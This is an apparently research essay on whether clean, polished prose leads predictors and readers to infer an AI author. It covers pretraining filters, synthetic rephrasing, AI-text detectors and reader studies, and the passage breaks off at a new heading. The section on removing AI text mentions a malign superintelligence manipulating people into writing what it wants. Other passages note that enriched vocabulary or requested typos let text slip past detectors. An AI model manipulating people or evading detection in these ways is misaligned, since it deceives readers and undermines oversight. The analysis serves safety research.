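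Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found that filtering did not generally favor AI text. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and ran them through a filtering pipeline like those developers use. The pipeline kept the most text from the human comments and from AI comments written by several models, each given a different angle. It kept less text from comments by a single model, apparently because they were more alike. Educational scores were similar for human and AI text, but YouTube comments have little educational value whoever writes them, so this is a weak test of how a filter would treat articles.

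Filters select for polish to some extent. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes checking that a classifier's top-ranked pages are informative and well structured, and that its lowest-ranked pages are poorly written or uninformative. Selecting for polish alone leaves the link between polish and AI authorship unchanged.

Suppose that 24% of texts are AI-written, that 60% of the AI texts and 20% of the human ones are clean, and that a filter keeps every clean text and a quarter of the rest. It keeps 70% of the AI texts and 40% of the human ones, which raises the AI share to 36%. Clean prose also becomes weaker evidence of AI authorship, with the likelihood ratio falling from 3 to 1.7, because half of the remaining human texts are now clean. The two changes cancel out, so a clean text has a 49% chance of being AI-written both before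 and after filtering.

The filter would change that 49% only if it treated AI text differently from equally clean human text. There seems to be no published test of whether quality classifiers do this.

### Text that models write for training

Developers also add AI text on purpose, usually by having a model rephrase web pages. The resulting text is AI-written, but its ideas mostly come from the original page. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong et al., 2025) used rephrasing partly because strict filters such as FineWeb-Edu's had removed 90% of the data, leaving too little for long training runs.

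In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) put the AI-rephrased text made for Nemotron-CC at two trillion tokens and that in another dataset, REWIRE, at 400 billion. Their own dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens of web pages that a model turned into tutorials, tables, math problems and lists of questions and answers. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and the work took about 14,700 hours of GPU time. Larger models mostly brought no further benefit, so cost is unlikely to stop developers from producing much more.

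Several recent models depend heavily on such collections. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from NVIDIA's Nemotron data. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), three releases of Nemotron-CC supply about 11.6 trillion of the 23 trillion tokens in the main training pool. The Nemotron data in both cases includes filtered web pages as well as synthetic text, so the AI-written part is smaller than these figures. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "targeted synthetic rephrasing at scale" for models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

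The best proportion of synthetic text in training data may be higher than the proportion of AI-written text on the web. When Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic proportion from 10% to 90%, small models scored best on benchmarks when it was 60% to 80%. Models trained on synthetic text alone did worse than those trained on a mixture, mainly on tests of common sense and everyday language. These models had at most a few billion parameters and were trained on only 21 billion tokens, so the best proportion could differ for a frontier model.

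Training on rephrased pages could teach a predictor to associate polish with AI more strongly than the open web does. On the web, AI and human pages differ in subject, age and venue as well as in wording. When a corpus contains both a rough page and its rephrased version, the two share a subject and differ mostly in wording. The contrast should be greatest in collections like REWIRE, which starts from low-quality pages, and smaller in most of the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, where the originals were already among the best-scoring pages in FineWeb.

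There are also reasons to expect a weaker link. A predictor can recognize much rephrased text by its format, so it may learn that AI writes tidy question-and-answer lists without concluding anything about a tidy essay. Rephrased text also isn't always tidy. In one comparison, only 68% of the math problems from the model later used for FinePhrase came with a complete solution, compared with 100% from a Qwen model. The less tidy text still trained better models, probably because it was more varied. Of 10,000 outputs from the Qwen model, 7,619 began with the same heading. Rephrased pages also usually don't mention that a model wrote them, so a predictor could learn their style very well and still not connect it with AI.

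### Removing AI text from a corpus

Hubinger and colleagues consider removing all AI-written text from the training data. In their camera analogy, developers would build a camera that never records an AI's output. The training data would still mention AIs, but the predictor might learn that no AI wrote the text it has to predict. Unlike training only on old text, this approach would let developers use new writing that they know to be human.

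Developers can easily leave out text that they had models write, because they know which text it is, though they would lose the benchmark gains. For the rest they need a detector. If $p$ is the AI share before filtering and $s$ the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, then, ignoring false positives,

$$\text{AI share of kept pages} = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With an AI share of 24% and a detector that catches 98% of AI pages, 0.48% of the original pages are AI pages that slip through and 76% are human pages. About 0.6% of the kept pages are then AI-written, or 6 million in a corpus of a billion pages. The detection rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram would leave far more:

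| Pages | AI share before | AI pages caught | AI share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages, very good detector | 24% | 98% | 0.6% |
| All languages, Open Pangram's rate for English | 24% | 72% | 8.1% |
| No English, Open Pangram's rate for other languages | 17% | 36% | 11.6% |

False positives hardly affect these shares. If the very good detector also removed 4.5% of the human pages, the AI share would be 0.66% instead of 0.63%. The more serious risk is that a detector might mistake polished human prose for AI and remove the texts from which a predictor could learn that people can write cleanly. Switching detectors would not necessarily help, because errors depend on the type of site. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites.

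Hubinger and colleagues object that if any AI text gets through, the training data contradicts the rule "never predict an AI", so the model is very unlikely to learn it. This is a good objection to relying on an absolute rule, but the model can still learn that AI authors are rare. At an AI share of 0.6%, the odds of an AI author are about 1 to 160. A feature three times as common in AI text would then imply only a 2% chance of an AI author, compared with 49% in the unfiltered corpus. Even imperfect removal could therefore make ordinary polished prose a much weaker sign of AI authorship. It would help much less when a prompt asks for superhuman work, because such work could easily be thousands of times more likely to come from an AI than from a person.

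Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that developers could control what a model learns from a cleaned corpus, because nobody fully understands how models generalize about the way their data were collected. For example, a model might learn only that its data contain no text in the styles the detector recognizes, and still predict text that newer AIs write in other styles.

The objection they consider perhaps the most damaging is that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. Even a perfect record of who typed each text would not exclude such writing. People already do something much milder when they copy out or lightly reword a chatbot's draft. Even if a predictor has learned that only humans write its data, it could still predict a human passing on an AI's words.

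## Whether AI prose contains fewer errors than human prose

A predictor can learn to treat clean prose as a sign of AI only if AI text is cleaner than the human text around it. There is fairly good evidence that AI text is cleaner than amateur writing in English, but only weak evidence that it is cleaner than edited prose. The answer also depends on which quality "polished" refers to.

### Correctness, smoothness and mannerisms

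The two parts of polish, correctness and smoothness, don't always go together. A legal notice can be correct but hard to read, and a good storyteller's first draft can flow well despite its typos.

Mannerisms typical of AI, such as stock phrases and frequent dashes, are not errors. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines an AI-written book, *The Inner Life of an AI*, in which "despite these challenges" appears 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty times. A proofreader would leave them all in. A carefully edited newspaper article can be just as correct without any of these habits. A predictor could therefore become very good at recognizing AI text by its mannerisms without learning anything about error-free prose in general.

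AI prose is probably not smoother than human prose. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, measured dozens of features in three collections of human and AI texts. In all three, AI sentences varied less in length, which readers might find smooth or monotonous. But the AI texts also scored as harder to read on the Flesch scale, which rates text with short words and short sentences as easier. Newer models may also write prose that is harder to read. Desai and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Clark and colleagues that models from different labs share a dense style that people find harder to read. The claim that AI prose is more polished therefore depends mainly on whether it is more correct.

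### Measuring errors by correcting them

The strongest evidence on correctness comes from a detector called GECScore, short for grammar error correction score. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, built it on the idea that a text with few errors should hardly change when a language model corrects its grammar. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the text with a request to correct the grammar errors.
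2. A program measures how similar the corrected version is to the original, by counting the two-word sequences they share.
3. The program compares this similarity with a threshold. Wu and colleagues chose the threshold using texts of known origin, so as to catch as many AI texts and clear as many human ones as possible.
4. If the similarity is above the threshold, the program labels the text as AI-written.

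For example, correcting "She go to school every day" replaces "go" with "goes". The original has five two-word sequences, and the correction changes two of them ("She go" and "go to"), so the similarity is 60%. A sentence with no errors would score 100%.

Wu and colleagues compared 500 human news articles and 500 human stories, all at least 300 words long, with matching texts written by five models. They gave each model the first sentence and the length of the human version. In a separate check, they had GPT-4o mark the errors. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits, while AI texts needed 0 to 10, often close to none.

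GECScore reached an average AUROC of 98.6%, with averages of 98.0% for news and 99.2% for stories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

The figure for news is suspiciously high. The results would roughly fit a threshold that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, which would mean that only one published news article in twenty has about as few errors as typical AI prose. That is hard to believe, because editors have already checked these articles, and Wu and colleagues note that the human news texts had relatively few grammatical errors.

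The likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini changes more than errors. Wu and colleagues expected this, arguing that language models tend to leave AI phrasing alone and "correct" unusual but acceptable human phrasing. To see how much this mattered, they replaced GPT-4o-mini with CoEdIT, a smaller model trained specifically for text editing. The average AUROC fell only to 94.8% for news and 98.1% for stories, so they concluded that real differences in errors accounted for most of the method's performance.

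That seems right for most of the models, but less so for GPT-4o, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4o-mini. On news by GPT-4o, the AUROC dropped from 99.0% to 89.9% with CoEdIT, the largest drop for any model in either genre. GPT-4o-mini may have left GPT-4o's sentences unchanged partly because it would have written them the same way.

The number of edits can also exceed the number of mistakes, since fixing one mistake can take several edits. The test covers only two genres and models from 2024 or earlier. The prompts asked those models to write as news or fiction writers, but someone who wants an AI to pass for a casual commenter can ask for slang and typos.

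### What grammar checkers find

A conventional grammar checker has no special liking for AI phrasing, and it finds a much smaller difference. Pudasaini and colleagues ran one called LanguageTool on their three collections and counted the problems it flagged. They report the average number per text, but the AI texts were shorter, so it is fairer to compare the number per thousand words:

| Collection | Flags per text, human | Flags per text, AI | Flags per 1,000 words, human | Flags per 1,000 words, AI |
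|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-CLEF (essays, news, fiction) | 14.1 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| COLING (Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers and others) | 5.3 | 4.5 | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Ghostbuster (student essays, stories, news) | 5.8 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Most of the apparent difference in the last two collections comes from differences in text length. Only PAN-CLEF has a large difference per word, and its human texts are unusual. Many are fiction from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and others come from people researchers had asked to disguise their writing style. A grammar checker would flag old spellings, dialect and deliberate disguise.

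These counts probably understate the real difference. Grammar checkers flag names, technical terms and odd formatting in both human and AI text, and these false alarms make the two groups look more similar than they are. The checkers also miss many errors that a careful reader would notice. The real difference is probably larger than LanguageTool measures and smaller than GECScore measures.

Other research adds little evidence. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025), a survey of 44 studies, cites only one for the claim that English AI text has fewer grammatical errors than human text. It also cites a study that found frequent grammatical mistakes in AI-written Japanese clinical text, as well as words in the wrong language or writing system. More than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

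Published error counts seem to cover models only up to about 2024. This gap matters less for English, because many of the AI texts that Wu and colleagues tested already needed almost no corrections. Newer models can't improve much on that, so the difference in errors between AI and human prose now depends mostly on how carefully the people wrote. In other languages, newer models may have gone from making more errors than people to making fewer. Clean prose would then be linked to AI authorship in newer web text, but not in older text.

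### Predictable wording and non-native writers

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) found that early detectors were more likely to mislabel English essays as AI-written if the writers were not native speakers. The opposite would be expected if AI prose contained fewer errors than human prose, because these writers presumably made more grammatical errors than native speakers.

The reason is that many of these detectors measured predictability. They used a language model to estimate the probability of each word given the words before it, and then combined the estimates into a score called perplexity. For a text of $N$ words,

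$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{earlier words})}$$

A low score means the wording was mostly predictable to the model. AI text tends to score low because models usually generate likely words. People with a smaller vocabulary also use common words and simple constructions, so their essays score low too.

When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them. If every word in an essay has a probability of 1 in 8, the essay's perplexity is 8. Replacing one word in ten with a word that has a probability of 1 in 256 raises the perplexity to about 11. The higher perplexity makes the detector less likely to flag the essay, even though an AI chose the new words.

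Correcting grammar can make text more predictable, because a mistake is usually a surprising word. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested this with 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, from before and after professional editing. The editors were native speakers working for Wordvice, which also employs one of the paper's authors. Wordvice's rules allowed the editors to use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite anything.

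Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the unedited and edited versions. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on how predictable the text is, from 25.2% to 31.6%. It lowered the false positive rate of MAGE, a classifier trained on examples of human and AI text, from 16.7% to 7.6%. With heavier editing, MAGE's scores moved further towards human, while the scores of the simplest predictability-based detectors moved further towards AI.

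The same human polish can therefore make prose look more like AI writing or less like it, depending on which features a program uses. This is a problem for the idea that a predictor must learn to associate polish with AI. It may instead learn something closer to MAGE's association of well-edited prose with human authors.

The absolute error rates in this study are less informative than the changes in those rates. Park and colleagues used one fixed cutoff for all 13 detectors, and the four simplest flagged almost every document, edited or not. The study also has no AI-written documents for comparison.

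Some newer detectors avoid most of these false alarms. Binoculars still uses predictability, but it compares how surprising a text is with how surprising a second language model's writing would be expected to be in the same place, so plain wording counts less against a writer when the subject calls for it. Binoculars flagged almost none of the documents that Park and colleagues tested, before or after editing. Pangram's detectors are trained classifiers. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of fully AI-written ones. They had removed doubtful material, such as old web pages with AI summaries added later, so errors will be more common on the open web.

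These results show that AI text has features much more distinctive than correctness, so correctness is less useful to a predictor that can detect them. Clean prose would matter most in a short prompt, where there may be too little text for the other features to appear.

### Human drafts that an AI has corrected

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when people use AI to correct their own writing, because the edited text can express a person's ideas with as few errors as AI-written text.

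If AI has already corrected a person's text, GECScore would probably label it as AI-written, since there would be little left to correct. Wu and colleagues excluded these texts from their tests as not strictly human-written. That is reasonable for a detector, but the 98.6% result therefore does not cover one of the most common uses of AI in writing.

Suppose that half of the texts in some setting are unedited human writing, 20% are human drafts that an AI corrected, and the remaining 30% were written by an AI that also came up with the ideas. Suppose also that 20% of the unedited human texts are error-free, compared with 90% of the texts an AI corrected or wrote. There is then an 82% chance that an AI corrected or wrote a given error-free text, but only a 49% chance that the ideas in it came from an AI. If the safety worry is about misaligned authors, the 49% is the relevant figure.

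Researchers disagree about how much AI editing makes a text AI prose. In one of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed a median of 2% of the words, yet they counted the wording of every edited text as AI prose. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when the changes exceed a threshold, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on edited texts. Another trained detector, ProseLens, recognized AI prose in only 48% of the texts that combined human ideas with AI wording, compared with 93% of those that were entirely AI. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that light polishing can lead a detector to classify a person's Arabic article as entirely AI-generated.

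People who use AI for help sometimes let it do more than light editing. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot available for brainstorming, drafting or feedback. Their submissions averaged more than 0.95 on a scale where 1 means an exact copy of something the chatbot wrote. These writers had nothing at stake, and a tutorial had encouraged them to try the chatbot, so people who care about a piece may well rewrite more. The measure also excludes the conversation before the final draft, in which a writer may have supplied all of the arguments.

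AI editing can also add mannerisms. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions reworded by a model and found that the reworded versions had more commas, fewer brackets, and possibly more dashes. A predictor that has learned these mannerisms might attribute a researcher's corrected draft to an AI even if all its ideas are the researcher's own.

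Human writing may be getting cleaner. Park and colleagues found that professional editing changed most detectors' scores much less in documents from after 2022 than in earlier ones. Editing lowered the average score from one detector, MAGE, by 0.13 in the earlier documents and 0.03 in the later ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. One possible reason is that many writers now correct a draft with AI before they send it to an editor. If so, unedited human text with many errors is becoming rarer, and clean prose will become weaker evidence of who had the ideas.

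### How common AI mannerisms have become

Pew Research Center counted four mannerisms on English web pages published after ChatGPT's release. One is "AI vocabulary", a list of 27 words and phrases that includes "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", as well as ordinary words like "key" and "significant". Another is negative parallelism, the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y".

The last column below is a rough estimate of how much more often each mannerism occurs in AI text. It assumes that AI wrote 35% of the words in the 2026 sample, in line with Pew's estimate for pages of this age, and that people still use each mannerism as often as they did in early 2023.

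| Mannerism | Uses per 10,000 words, first half of 2023 | Uses per 10,000 words, 2026 | Estimated rate in AI text, relative to human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 11.2 | 3.7 times |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 55.5 | 2.8 times |
| AI vocabulary | 11.9 | 26.0 | 4.4 times |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 times |

These estimates would be too high if people have picked up the habits from AI, and too low if the early pages already contained much AI text. The early figures may also be unreliable, because few pages in those snapshots could have been published after ChatGPT's release.

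The mannerisms spread at different times. AI vocabulary jumped to 21.4 uses per 10,000 words in the second half of 2023 and has risen only slowly since. Em dashes stayed at about 4 to 6 per 10,000 words until early 2025 and then almost doubled. This fits other evidence that early models used few dashes. Terčon and Dobrovoljc cite studies in which AI text had fewer dashes than human text, and the expert readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) still described AI text as avoiding them.

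Mannerisms such as frequent dashes are evidence of a particular generation of models, whereas English AI text has typically been correct across generations. A predictor trained on text up to 2026 may treat dashes as a strong sign of AI, but that association could be outdated within a year or two. Correctness is weaker evidence of AI authorship than dashes are, but it stays useful for longer.

Dolezal and colleagues compared the writing style of websites in 33 monthly samples and found no significant relationship between uniformity of style and the share of AI text. The sites did become more alike in meaning and more positive in tone as AI text increased. Clean text may therefore be a better sign of AI when its tone is also positive.

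### Casual writing, news and edited books

A clean text is stronger evidence of AI authorship in settings where fewer people write cleanly. The table below assumes that 95% of AI texts are clean and that a third of all texts are AI-written. The shares of clean human texts are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured them in a comparable way.

| Setting | Human texts that are clean | Likelihood ratio of a clean text | Chance of AI if clean | Chance of AI if it has errors |
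|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual writing | 20% | 4.8 | 70% | 3% |
| News | 80% | 1.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Edited books | 95% | 1.0 | 33% | 33% |

In casual writing, the number of errors probably distinguishes AI prose from human prose well. GECScore did best on the stories that Wu and colleagues used, which are amateur fiction from a Reddit forum. But all of those stories had at least 300 words, and most comments are much shorter. At around 100 words, some versions of the method fell to an AUROC of about 80%, because writers have fewer chances to make mistakes in a short text.

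Errors are also stronger evidence of a human author than their absence is of an AI author. In the table, the chance that an AI wrote a comment rises from 33% to 70% if the comment has no errors and falls to 3% if it has some. This difference would shrink if people often asked models to include mistakes.

For news, the evidence conflicts. GECScore separated human and AI articles well, but probably for reasons other than errors, and the grammar checker found almost no difference in a collection that was partly news. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that two human journalists differ more in their grammar than a journalist and a model do, so a model resembles an average human author. The study used old models, but its finding is what we would expect if editors and AI training both push prose towards the same standard. Clean wording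 in a news article should therefore raise the odds of AI authorship only slightly.

Edited books have been studied the least. Publishers remove most real errors, so correctness alone should be almost no help in telling whether a person or an AI wrote the book. But good fiction often breaks rules on purpose, with sentence fragments, dialect and invented words. This may partly explain why LanguageTool flagged the human texts in PAN-CLEF nearly twice as often per word as the AI ones. If so, a predictor trained on books might learn to associate AI with strict conformity to standard usage, and would still predict a human author for well-edited but unconventional prose.

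## How readers and reviewers interpret polished writing

Human readers, like a predictor, often have to guess a text's author from the text alone. If people can use polish to pick out AI text, a predictor could too. Their failure would be weaker evidence that a predictor can't, because detectors and language models can find patterns that readers miss.

Readers also post their suspicions online, and a predictor trained on many comments that an essay is too perfect to be human could learn that people associate flawless prose with AI. It might then make the same association when predicting authorship, even if the error rates in its corpus don't support it. Studies of readers can't show how strong this effect would be, because a bias can be much larger in models than in people. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had 556 people and 13 models choose which of two passages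 better matched a literary style. Swapping the correct author labels raised the share choosing the AI passage by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models.

### Errors as a cue before ChatGPT

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental profiles, some written by real users and some by language models that predate ChatGPT. In the three main experiments, they correctly identified the source 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback raised accuracy much above chance.

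When participants explained their judgments, some attributed grammatical errors to a poor AI and others to a fallible person. People's accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong, so Jakesch and colleagues also had 1,300 other people mark the profiles for grammatical problems, and compared these marks with the judgments. Participants were 5% more likely to call a profile AI-written if it had grammatical problems, but such profiles were 15% less likely to be AI-written.

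Even readers who correctly took clean grammar as a sign of AI authorship would have gained little from it. The markers found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the AI profiles and 19.6% of the human ones, so an AI profile was only 1.06 times as likely to be clean as a human one. With equal numbers of AI and human profiles, a clean profile had a 51% chance of being AI-written and a flawed one 43%. Nonsense and repetition were better cues, and a simple rule based on them would have identified the source 58.8% of the time.

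### Readers who write with AI

Some readers have since become much better at recognizing AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, from January 2025, reports a test with 300 English nonfiction articles. Half came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A model wrote the other half, working from the title, subtitle and approximate length of each published article. Readers labeled every article as human or AI and explained each choice in a paragraph.

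Four readers who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, identifying 57% of the AI-written ones and mistaking about half of the human-written ones for AI. Five readers who often wrote or edited with AI identified 93% of the AI-written articles and mistook 3% of the human-written ones for AI. The majority vote of these five misclassified one of the 300 articles in the full set.

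However, the researchers chose the five partly for their accuracy. One had stood out in a pilot. The other four came from ten recruits with similar backgrounds, and qualified by passing a short test of difficult articles and then labeling at least 90% of the first 60 articles correctly. The remaining 240 articles are therefore a fairer test, and the majority vote was also wrong on only one of those. The five clearly had the skill, but frequent use of AI doesn't guarantee it, since six of the ten recruits did not qualify.

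GPT-4o found that 24.8% of the five readers' 1,500 explanations mentioned grammar or punctuation, compared with 53.1% for vocabulary and 35.9% for sentence structure. The 24.8% includes explanations pointing to either a human or an AI author, whether or not the reader was right, and remarks such as praise for a human article's varied use of dashes and brackets, so it doesn't measure how often readers treated flawless prose as a sign of AI. But the five readers agreed that faultless grammar suggests AI and small errors suggest a person. One of them explained an AI verdict by writing that "there's nothing off about the grammar or syntax in this piece".

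Professionals had proofread the human articles, so it is surprising that errors helped the readers at all. The readers may have been reacting more to looser usage than to mistakes. In a guide compiled from the readers' clues, the researchers wrote that people generally follow the rules of grammar and punctuation less strictly than AI does, which can be true even of copyedited prose.

The five readers' success is weak evidence that polish is a useful cue. The two least accurate readers particularly emphasized correct grammar and AI's habit of listing things in threes. One caught 88% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones, and the other caught only 59%. The remaining three each caught at least 93% and wrongly flagged no more than 7%. Two people are too few to show that relying on grammar misleads readers, and other habits also made these two less accurate. The reader who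 caught 59% took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. OpenAI's o1-pro used both, so this reader caught only 17% of its articles, and none of those it wrote when the researchers told it to avoid AI habits.

Readers' explanations of their judgments may also leave out what influenced them. Tabach showed 251 judges pairs of opinion pieces without telling them that both writers had used the same chatbot. In each pair, one writer had expected an AI detector to check the piece. The judges picked that writer's piece as the human one 54% of the time, although the two groups of texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured. The study used only 41 pieces, so a few unusual ones could have produced this result.

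### Whether the meaning of errors reversed

AI profiles already had fewer grammatical problems than human ones in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, and error counts for later models also suggest that AI text has fewer errors. But some readers' beliefs about errors changed. Participants in the earlier study were slightly more likely to suspect AI authorship when text had errors, whereas the five experts in the later study were more suspicious of text without them.

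The evidence for a general shift in opinion is weaker than the evidence for a difference between experienced and inexperienced readers. Nobody seems to have tested the same readers before and after ChatGPT came out. The two studies used different kinds of text, and the evidence for the newer belief comes from five people. The four inexperienced readers in the later study still expected people to write more correctly than AI. If opinion did shift, it happened between June 2022, when Jakesch and colleagues first released their results, and the turn of 2025. The obvious explanation would be ChatGPT, which came out in that period and gave many people their first regular experience of AI prose.

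### Accusations in book reviews

Book reviews give some idea of what readers write about AI unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. About 4.4% of the reviews expressed such a suspicion. The share was 35.1% (only 13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories.

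The reviewers who suspected AI authorship complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78). They did not typically complain that a book was too perfect. Some cited concrete evidence, such as chatbot replies in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for formulaic writing.

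A predictor trained on these reviews would learn to associate AI with shallow, badly presented books, which would weaken any association between AI and polish. However, Dibia searched only critical reviews for suspicions of AI authorship. Someone who found a book suspiciously smooth but enjoyed it would probably have given it four or five stars, so remarks about overly perfect prose could be more common than this sample suggests.

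### Scientific manuscripts

Reviewers and employers also use writing to judge the quality of the work behind it. Clean prose might once have been stronger evidence of good ideas than it is now, which would affect what a predictor learns about ideas.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three repositories. They looked for AI assistance in the abstracts by comparing their wording with older human abstracts and with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They scored the complexity of the writing on the Flesch scale. For preprints from 2023 onwards, they also checked which had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

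More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detected AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The pattern held in all three repositories and after controls for field and month. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

The study is better evidence about elaborate style than about clean prose. Both simple and complex sentences can contain errors or be free of them, so complexity doesn't measure polish. The other features that showed the same reversal, including promotional language, don't measure correctness either.

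The reversal may have a simpler explanation than AI wording hiding weak research. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI-assisted papers had more complex writing on average, so among those papers, complexity may partly measure how much of the text AI wrote. A paper in which AI corrected a few sentences would score lower on complexity than one it drafted entirely. If researchers who hand over more of the writing also put less work into the research, papers with more complex writing would do worse even if reviewers ignored the style. Effort per paper may be lower, since authors who adopted AI later posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts than similar authors who had not, depending on the repository. Under either explanation, a predictor could learn to expect weaker ideas from elaborate AI prose.

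### Job applications

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A random half received suggestions for fixing spelling, grammar and style in their profiles. They were 8% more likely to be hired than the other half, with a 95% interval from 3% to 13%.

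Employers rated the workers who had received help from the tool at 8.84 out of 10 and the others at 8.835. If employers had treated clean writing as a sign of ability, the tool would have misled them, and they should have been disappointed with the people they hired. The similar ratings favor another explanation, that clean writing makes a person's skills easier to see. On this evidence, polish was never much of a signal of ability on that platform, so AI could not have destroyed it.

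AI seems to have weakened the value of a tailored application. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and 2024. A language model scored about 1.6 million of them, including all those from before ChatGPT, on nine criteria. Five concerned how well the application addressed the particular job, and the other four were generic, including whether the English was clear and mostly grammatical. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for about $26 less. By spring 2024, it helped only as much as asking for $11 to $15 less.

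These figures understate the decline because the scores had become more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. Among the applications that employers probably read, each point on the 18-point scale was worth about $9 before ChatGPT and $3 afterwards. Applications that took longer to write also tended to score higher before ChatGPT, but among those written with the platform's own AI tool, they tended to score lower.

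Even before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring but not measurably for the generic criteria. Two differences between the studies could explain why correcting profiles nevertheless raised hiring by 8% in the experiment. Galdin and Silbert combined grammar with three other criteria, which could hide a modest effect, and they studied applications for single jobs, whereas the experiment changed newcomers' profiles. Their evidence for a lost signal therefore concerns effort and relevance and has little bearing on correct English.

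In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million job applications from the months around the April 2023 launch of an AI cover-letter tool. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between a cover letter and the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' past records. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the tool may not have caused all of the decline.

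Employers could not see who had used the tool, and well-tailored letters lost value even when their writers had not used it. If employers were responding to the spread of AI, their behavior was consistent with Bayes' rule, because a well-tailored letter is weaker evidence of effort once AI produces many of them. A predictor that cannot tell who wrote a clean text would have to discount it in the same way.

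## Whether language models infer an AI author from polished prose

When asked directly, the best current models can tell AI prose from human prose with very few mistakes. There is much less evidence that they rely on polish to do so, or that a model makes the same judgment while predicting how a text continues.

### GPT-3.5's guess about its own essay

In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues published a sample that was an early sign that a model might attribute its own writing to an AI. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a few paragraphs of generalities about jobs and misuse. When they then added "This article was written by", it answered "an AI writer". When they put the same words before the essay instead, it answered "Sophia".

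They offer two explanations for the difference. The model may have recognized that the essay read like AI output. Or it may have learned that a sentence naming the author at the end of an article usually means the author is an AI, in which case the prose had no effect. The subject probably mattered too, since an essay about AI is an obvious place to reveal that an AI wrote it. This model came out before ChatGPT, when AI had written very little of the web, so a high base rate of AI text can't be the reason.

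The sample doesn't show that the model gave most of its probability to an AI author, although Hubinger and colleagues took it to imply this. They generated it at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token. Human authors have thousands of different names, so if the model gave them a total probability of 80%, split among those names, "an AI writer" could still come first with 20%.

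They also caution that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. When they tried the same prompts again later, the outputs had changed, apparently because OpenAI had altered the model. The sample shows that a model can attribute its own text to an AI, but not that it did so because the essay was polished.

### Asking 72 models who wrote a text

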